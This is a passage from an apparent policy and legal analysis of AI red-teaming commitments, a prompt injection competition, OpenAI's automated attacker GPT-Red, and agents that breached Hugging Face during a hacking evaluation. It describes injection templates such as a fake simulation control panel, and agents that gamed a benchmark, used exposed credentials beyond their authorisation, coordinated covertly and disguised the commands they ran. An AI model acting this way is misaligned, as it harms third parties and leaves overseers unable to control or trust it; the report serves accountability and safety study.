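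The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The AI Act probably meets that condition in the EU, but the state laws in California and New York don't mention red teaming, so the commitments arguably still stand in the United States.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies commit to following current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats". The more detailed paragraphs are weaker. They ask companies to consider outside evaluation results "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company could apparently meet the second request by explaining that no outsiders take part.

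The G7's October 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" and a combination of methods, such as red teaming. Developers should test at several checkpoints, publish the red-teaming results, and try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The risks they should consider include models that train other models, which would cover a system like Anthropic's automated researchers.

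### External, independent, expert and human testing

An external red teamer may not be independent of the company, may know little about the risk even if independent, and may have a model write the attacks. Even so, people often treat "external red teaming" as if it meant "red teaming by independent human experts".

External testing can be automated. The outside organisations that tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro used methods ranging from hands-on red teaming to automated testing, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

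OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though never on condition of a particular result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about models that aren't yet public. It gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons, and both are legitimate, but an assessor who needs the developer's approval to publish is less independent than one who doesn't.

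Experts can also contribute by assessing a model's capabilities. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming, which is meant to stress-test particular safeguards.

| Text | Outside testers | Independence or expertise | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Required | Independent domain experts for major releases | Not mentioned |
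| Seoul | Required as a best practice | Independent evaluators, but only as an example | Not mentioned |
| Hiroshima | Recommended | Independence, but not expertise | Not mentioned |

### What companies report about outside testing

The November 2025 comparison covers the companies' leading models at that time. It shows how differently they had interpreted similar promises.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication of results |
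|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Between two and three weeks | After company review; freely for tests of the released model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | After company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations | Between three and five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed organisations | More than five weeks | After company review |
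| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An institute under China's industry ministry | Not given | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | Not given | Not given |

Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, yet the comparison found no mention of outside testing for its Llama 4 model. Meta may have arranged such tests without disclosing them, but then the public couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise. OpenAI's list is by far the longest, but its outside testers finished only after the company had widely deployed GPT-5 internally. Many of them measured dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, instead of trying to break the model's safeguards.

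In a newer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders: independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed, although Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. The grades also cover internal testing and reflect the experts' judgement, so a failing grade doesn't prove that no outsider tested the company's models.

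Companies also make commitments in their safety frameworks. According to the index, Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits. The index's experts recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta arrange audits of their own frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version in August 2026. For Astra, OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", wording that leaves the choice of testers to OpenAI.

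Companies can also withdraw such promises. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative. Those pledges concern pauses, not testing, but nothing in the three texts prevents a company from weakening its red-teaming promises too. California's SB 53 offers some protection, but only while a published framework is in force.

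Outside testing has its own risks, particularly when testers receive models with fewer safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity test.

### The 2025 prompt injection competition

The best recent evidence on what human red teamers can do comes from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with a prize pool of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The participants were outsiders, but the competition wasn't fully independent of the companies whose models they attacked, because leading AI companies sponsored it alongside the UK AI Security Institute.

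The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that use tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario specified where the attack would go and what harmful action it had to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email. The attack has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

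In nearly every scenario the agent also had to hide what it had done, because a user who sees only a normal-looking answer has no reason to intervene. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise the text as often as they liked before submitting it.

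Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants evidently hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

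Skill was very unevenly distributed. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes. Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attack templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and found five main groups. In the most successful group, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, similar to the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, and gave it a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. One participant supplied every attack in that group, and three of the other groups also each came from a single participant.

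Attacks that broke the strongest models were also the most useful. The organisers later compiled a benchmark that includes 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5. When they tried these on the other models, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A few dozen attacks by skilled people can therefore reveal more about a robust model than thousands of attacks that work only on weak models.

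These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger, and real attackers seldom have that information. The organisers had also switched off the filters that some of the models normally run with. On the other hand, participants could plant text in only one place and couldn't build up an attack over several turns.

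### How GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI used an internal copy of this competition to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. It removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the result with OpenAI's claim that the approach outpaces human attackers.

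It isn't clear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's post presents both figures as shares of scenarios, but its paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate. The 13% can hardly be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. The competition's benchmark contains 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108 attacks, so people must have broken the model in at least 13 scenarios. That is 32% of the 41 scenarios, and the true share is probably higher because GPT-5.1 was added to the competition late and was tested on only some of them.

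The 13% is probably an average over human attacks, including many by people with little skill, unless OpenAI's copy contained a very different selection of scenarios. The 84% is what one strong attacker achieved after practising on its target. A company worried about criminals would want to know how GPT-Red compares with the best participants, or with all of them together.

GPT-Red also had better access than people did, because its query tool let it test many variants of an attack on GPT-5.1. People typed their attacks into a web page without knowing which model they faced, and they divided their time among 13 models. Another comparison in OpenAI's paper suggests that access matters a lot. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could use the query tool.

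But access doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-Red still outperformed GPT-5.5 when both had the tool. In another of OpenAI's tests, the two models used the same set-up to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

The conditions may have differed in other ways too. The competition's organisers had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, whereas OpenAI ran its later tests in these scenarios with roughly a high level of reasoning. Such comparisons often have unequal conditions. In the human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

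The result is also limited to one defending model, GPT-5.1, which predates OpenAI's training with precursors of GPT-Red. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks will resist many of the tactics GPT-Red uses most, so people with different ideas might do relatively better against it.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the organisers fixed the scenarios in advance, including what the agent was doing, where the attack would go and what harm it should cause. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, it leaves out the part of red teaming in which someone notices a danger nobody had listed.

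The comparison is good evidence that GPT-Red can break a known type of agent in a known type of scenario far more reliably than a typical participant. It is weak evidence about how GPT-Red compares with the most skilled people, and no evidence about finding new kinds of harm.

People and models can also arrive at the same idea. The fake chain of thought, the attack GPT-Red is best known for, was the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Participants used it in almost 14,000 attacks, 4.3% of which succeeded. GPT-Red's advantage therefore lies at least partly in how well it adapts such an idea to a particular target.

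### Scale and human judgement

OpenAI argues for automation because human red teaming takes too long and produces too few attacks to train on. The argument is convincing for training. The competition yielded 8,648 successful attacks in three weeks, spread over 13 models, while an automated loop can attack every new checkpoint of a single model and adjust as the defender improves.

The case is weaker for a final test before release. Each successful attack in the competition cost about $4.60 in prize money. The full cost was higher, since Gray Swan had to build the scenarios and most participants worked for little or nothing. But a company that spends as much on one safety training run as on a production run can afford to pay skilled people to attack the result. Because their attacks don't come from GPT-Red, they can also expose a weakness that GPT-Red and its defenders share.

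*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives four reasons for using outside people, and automation weakens some more than others. One is to stress-test safeguards, which GPT-Red does very well. Another is to bring in expertise, such as knowledge of medicine or regional politics. Models now have much of this knowledge, but someone still has to judge whether an answer would be dangerous in practice.

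The third reason is to discover new risks. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A loop would have caught this only if someone had already set its judge to check for it. The fourth reason is independence, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Improving GPT-Red cannot provide this independence, because OpenAI would still own the attacker and choose what to publish.

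Some researchers would therefore use automation to direct and extend human work. Commenting on GPT-Red for *MIT Technology Review*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said she expects human expertise to remain very important and thinks it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed (CSET, *Meet GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI already combines human and automated work to some extent by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and having it search for variations. The holodeck template from the competition would have been an ideal starting point for this, because a model could have tried one person's idea in every scenario within hours.

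This division of labour seems better than relying on people or models alone. Few people can write thousands of variants without losing concentration, and rewarding a model for achieving its assigned goals does little to make it look beyond them. The risk is that a company keeps the human role in name only, for example by asking outside testers to confirm attacks the loop has already found. Testers need enough time and freedom to choose their own targets if they are to add anything.

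#### Sparing people harmful material

Automation can also protect testers. Someone who red-teams a chatbot for sexual abuse, suicide or torture has to imagine and write such material and read the replies, possibly for weeks. If a model can write most of the attacks, an employer needs a strong reason to have people do it.

This argument hardly applies to prompt injection, where a typical attack in the competition tried to open a garage door or get bad code approved. It is much stronger for violent or sexual content, though even there automation doesn't remove the exposure completely, because people still have to check the judge. A reviewer who reads only the attacks that worked may see a higher concentration of disturbing material than the person who would have written them.

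Employers can reduce the harm by limiting hours, rotating the work, letting reviewers decline certain subjects and having people read only as many verdicts as they need to check the judge. Protecting testers is a good reason to automate repetitive attacks, but not to exclude outside experts who are willing to do the work and know what to look for.

### Whether automated red teaming alone keeps the promises

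OpenAI says it will continue to use GPT-Red "alongside human and third-party red-teaming", so for OpenAI the question is partly hypothetical. But other developers may be tempted to rely on an automated loop alone, particularly if it outperforms their human testers.

A developer that relied only on its own loop would break the White House commitment, because that testing is internal, however good it is. Hiring another company to run an attacker model would make the testing external, but the developer would still have to draw on independent domain experts. The experts wouldn't need to write the attacks. A virologist, for example, could set the attacker's goals and read the replies that the judge marked as harmful.

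The purpose of the White House commitment is an even clearer reason to involve outside people. Most of the companies already ran internal red-teaming exercises in 2023, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Under the commitment, all of them newly agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. The text also gives public confidence as a reason for red teaming, and a success rate that nobody outside the company can check does little to build it.

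The Seoul commitments, as worded, are the easiest to satisfy with automation. An in-house loop would again not count as external, but an outside firm with its own attacker model would be enough, because the pledge on red teaming doesn't require independence or domain expertise. The purpose of the testing is harder to meet with automation, because it should find "novel" threats as well as severe ones. GPT-Red and Anthropic's automated researchers work on targets they are given, so a developer would still need people to look for threats that nobody has listed.

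The Hiroshima code calls for a combination of methods, so automated red teaming alone does not satisfy it, even if an independent organisation carries it out. A developer could meet the wording without human attackers by adding, for example, benchmarks and an analysis of the model's internal activity, as long as independent outsiders did some of the testing.

The code is meant to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. A loop can contribute more to this than occasional human red teaming because it can test every checkpoint, and its logs can help make the data and the training process traceable. But decisions should also be traceable under the code, and a log of attacks won't record why the company's staff considered the remaining failures acceptable.

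## The Hugging Face break-in and legal responsibility for automated agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a capability evaluation that OpenAI was running to measure how well its models could hack. The evaluation was not a safety training loop, because there was no defender for the agents to attack and OpenAI to retrain. It is still relevant to accountability because it resembled a closed loop in other ways. People chose the tasks, models and safeguards, a program scored the results, and the agents worked for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed what they were doing. Outsiders then had to work out from OpenAI's records what had happened and who should answer for it.

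### What happened in July 2026

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work. The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

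OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and they found they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had no honest way to succeed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flags without exploiting anything. They didn't submit those flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass. Instead, the agents tried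 to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | An agent gains administrator access to the software store, where agents are already leaving messages |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses several evaluations and replaces the store, which wipes the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI approves a restart |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
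| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join in |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

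### What METR's investigators could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection would have made the agents look more intent on attacking than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They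 concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages, which is about as firm a conclusion as a sample of 100 can support.

The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal benchmark solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and his colleagues had a model analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In that analysis, roughly 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the more common motive.

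The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but of 533 agents on the board before the attack, over 90% took part. Clear instructions therefore weren't an adequate safeguard, and a developer that knows this can't rely on them next time.

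### What the investigators could not establish

Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The message board is also much weaker evidence because the agents it describes could have edited it. They had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, though the investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages.

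Most transcripts were also too long for the investigators to read everything themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, and it produced more than a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had a second copy check the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Anthropic took a similar risk when it used Opus 4.8 as both researcher and monitor.

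OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These cover the models, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. They do not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, or who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person knew about the events of June 26. A court would need to know these things to decide whether OpenAI was careless.

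OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in crash investigations. That criticism is fair if the aim is to assign fault. For studying how the agents behaved, the investigators had better access than outside testers usually get, and OpenAI widened it when they pointed out gaps.

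### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares.

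Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and might deceive or cause damage to finish a task. It still tested them without the safeguards it builds into its public models, in an environment they could escape from. In the weeks before the attack, it also ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

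METR's timeline gives this last point some support, because an agent had gained administrator access 11 days before the restart. It also gives OpenAI a possible defense, since the company noticed the outage, paused some of its tests and replaced the software store before it continued. Whether that was reasonable depends on what staff knew by July 7. If they knew only about an outage and a security flaw, replacing the store might have seemed sufficient. But if they had read the messages and knew that agents were helping each other cheat, they had reason to expect the agents to try again.

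The claim about inadequate safeguards is partly a claim that OpenAI deceived the public. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, and Bonta calls those assurances misleading. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This part of the case may be easier to prove than the rest, because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct without settling how predictable the agents were.

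The two sides also disagree about records. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Fifteen other states have demanded that the company preserve its evidence, according to Park at Forkast News.

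OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the safeguards as tighter network controls, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the agents' reasoning and changes to model training.

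If every developer struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But the attack is harder to call unforeseeable if developers had all identified the problem before July. Other developers may soon face the same charge. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups use the same California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI.

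The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he describes. More importantly, he wants a court order that would change how the company tests its models.

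The case has barely begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on November 23, describes Bonta's allegations, which no court has yet tested. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Two laws on the defence that "the AI did it"

In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. A California law, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a defence based on the same idea. When someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

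AB 316 creates no new right to sue and doesn't make a developer liable without fault. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly to blame. OpenAI couldn't tell a court that it isn't liable because the agents acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to attack Hugging Face. A developer can therefore still cite the unpredictability of AI to dispute foreseeability, which makes its records of earlier tests some of the most important evidence. It's uncertain whether AB 316 applies to Bonta's suit, because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff and the state is suing on behalf of the public.

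The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

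A model that was on sale before that date, such as GPT-5.6, stays under the older rules unless its developer modifies it substantially, in which case it counts as a new product from the day of the change. A small patch against one kind of prompt injection probably wouldn't count as substantial, but many rounds of retraining might. Under the new directive, a developer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

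Claimants often can't see inside the product, so the directive helps them in two ways. First, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The other consists of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

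- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. With a complicated product, proving a defect or its effect may be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume whatever the claimant cannot prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

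### An invented claim under both laws

Suppose a developer trains an email agent in a closed loop and releases it in January 2027. As in the earlier example, the judge counted 600 successful attacks in the first round and 150 in the second. The developer kept these totals but deleted the attacks, replies and verdicts. A criminal then sends Maria, who uses the agent at home, an email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, deleting her family photographs and transferring $4,000 to the criminal.

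In California, Maria could sue for negligence. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but Maria would still have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. She might suspect that the judge that scored the attacks missed many successful ones. If the developer had saved the replies, her expert could re-score them. Without them, the expert could only attack the released model, which might show that the agent is vulnerable now but not what the developer knew at release.

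The missing records would therefore hurt Maria's case more than the developer's, because she has the burden of proof. A California jury may draw conclusions from a party's deliberate suppression of evidence, but routine deletion long before any dispute probably wouldn't count as suppression. She could argue instead that a careful developer would have kept the records, and the low cost of storage would support her argument. The developer could also blame the criminal or argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular trick. California courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the $4,000 may be harder to recover than the value of the photographs.

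In the EU, Maria wouldn't need to show carelessness. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, so it covers the photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so she would have to claim for the transfer under other law, such as contract or the rules on payments. If she were a photographer and the agent had deleted her professional photos, the directive wouldn't cover their loss either.

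Maria would probably ask the court to order disclosure of the attacks and verdicts. The developer would reply that it no longer has them and that the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. It is unclear whether a court would then presume a defect. If the developer had deleted the records after Maria complained, a court would have good reason to treat the deletion as a failure to disclose. But the presumption might not apply if it had deleted them a year earlier under an ordinary policy, and a developer could then benefit from keeping few records.

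Maria has a better case under the rule for complicated products. She could argue that nobody outside the company can explain how the agent came to obey the email, and that the missing records make this even harder. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely. An expert could provide good evidence of that by getting similar emails to work on the same version of the agent. The developer deleted the records that might have been its best defence, so it would have to rebut the presumption with two totals from a judge that no one can check.

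Under the directive, the criminal's role wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to Maria. The developer might argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The directive allows this defence, though member states can exclude it in some circumstances, but it would be difficult to make for an attack as well known as prompt injection. Maria would have three years to bring a claim from when she learned of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, and her right would normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. The EU code also asks developers to keep descriptions of their tests for ten years, and the time limit on claims is a good reason to keep the attacks themselves for as long.

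### The responsibility gap

Maria might win compensation even if nobody is to blame. Some philosophers think this will happen often with systems that learn. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the traditional view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires knowing enough about how it will behave. The programmer of an ordinary machine writes its rules and can predict what it will do. But a system that learns forms its own rules from experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The machine can't be responsible either, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

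Closed loops seem to fit this description well. Suppose that at Maria's developer, Ana chose the attacker's goals, Ben chose the rewards and the judge, and Carla approved the release. None of them wrote the attacks or the agent's replies, and none could have predicted that one email would make the agent delete photographs.

But people are often responsible for harm that they couldn't predict in detail. A driver who reads messages at the wheel can't know whom the car will hit, but is still to blame for the crash. Ana, Ben and Carla knew that prompt injection could make an agent delete files, and they had chosen how hard to look for it. If Ben never had anyone check the judge's verdicts, he took a familiar kind of risk. The argument from control is more convincing if no competent developer would have thought of that kind of harm. The July attack falls between these cases. Nobody could have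 predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face because of a check that didn't exist, but after June 26 it was foreseeable that agents would misuse the software store to cheat.

Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that a responsibility gap depends on whether people decide in advance who will answer for a system, not on the technology itself. They can also refuse to release a system that nobody understands well enough. This reply works well for the loop, because Carla could have refused to release the agent until somebody had tested the judge. It works less well if a company makes Carla responsible only on paper. She would have to explain the decision, but she would deserve blame only if she had a fair chance to make a better one.

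*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates blame from the duty to explain a decision, the public's right to such explanations and the duty to prevent harm. A gap in blame doesn't have to create gaps in the other three. Even if Ana did nothing wrong, she can explain why she left some attacks out of the threat model and add them next time.

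#### Many hands

Responsibility can also disappear because too many people share it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and Nissenbaum (1996) applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Large teams write programs that include parts from other companies, so a fatal error may have no single author. Nissenbaum also warned that people would blame the computer, the defence AB316 now prohibits.

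In Maria's case, Ana might say that her goals were reasonable and the judge failed. Ben might say that the judge came from another company, and Carla might say that she relied on a reported success rate of 1.5%. Each excuse sounds plausible by itself. Thompson argues that responsibility doesn't shrink just because others contributed. Each person's responsibility depends on what they did, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently.

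This answer is convincing when named people made the main choices in the loop, but only if they left a record. For example, an email in which Ben warned Carla that the judge was unreliable would shift much of the blame to her, while a test report he never sent her would shift it back to him. Without such evidence, no one can tell which of the three excuses are valid, even though everyone knows who made the choices. It is also possible that each of them acted sensibly on the information they had and that the company never made anyone responsible for checking the judge. In that case, the fault lies with whoever designed the process, and the company has to answer for it as an organisation.

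#### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that one person takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as part of a car collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice handling such an emergency.

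*Robots, law and the retribution gap* (Danaher, 2016) helps to explain why this happens. Danaher argues that people want to punish someone for serious harm, but when a robot has caused it, they may find no one who deserves punishment and settle on a scapegoat. Compensation doesn't remove the desire to punish, so even a generous product liability law wouldn't solve the problem.

Several people in a safety training loop could become crumple zones. A reviewer could become one by reading a small sample of the judge's verdicts and missing the important one. So could Maria, if the agent asked her to confirm the deletion and she clicked "yes" without understanding the request. Even Carla could, if the company gave her only an hour and a single percentage, because her signature would then serve mainly to identify someone for the public to blame.

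Companies should still name decision-makers, because otherwise the problem of many hands would return. A company can make sure that the people it names have the information, time and authority to stop a release. The EU code helps by dividing responsibility among the board and senior executives, which places part of the duty above the person who signs. For Carla, the test would be whether she could have seen the judge's error rate before she approved the release, and whether the company would have accepted a refusal.

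## The records that would let others check a loop

Maria's expert couldn't re-score the attacks because the developer had kept two totals and deleted the rest. Outsiders who want to check real loops face similar obstacles.

| | Atlas loop | GPT-Red | Anthropic's automated researchers | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the attacks | A trained attacker model | GPT-Red | Mostly people, through public benchmarks | The defender model in a second role |
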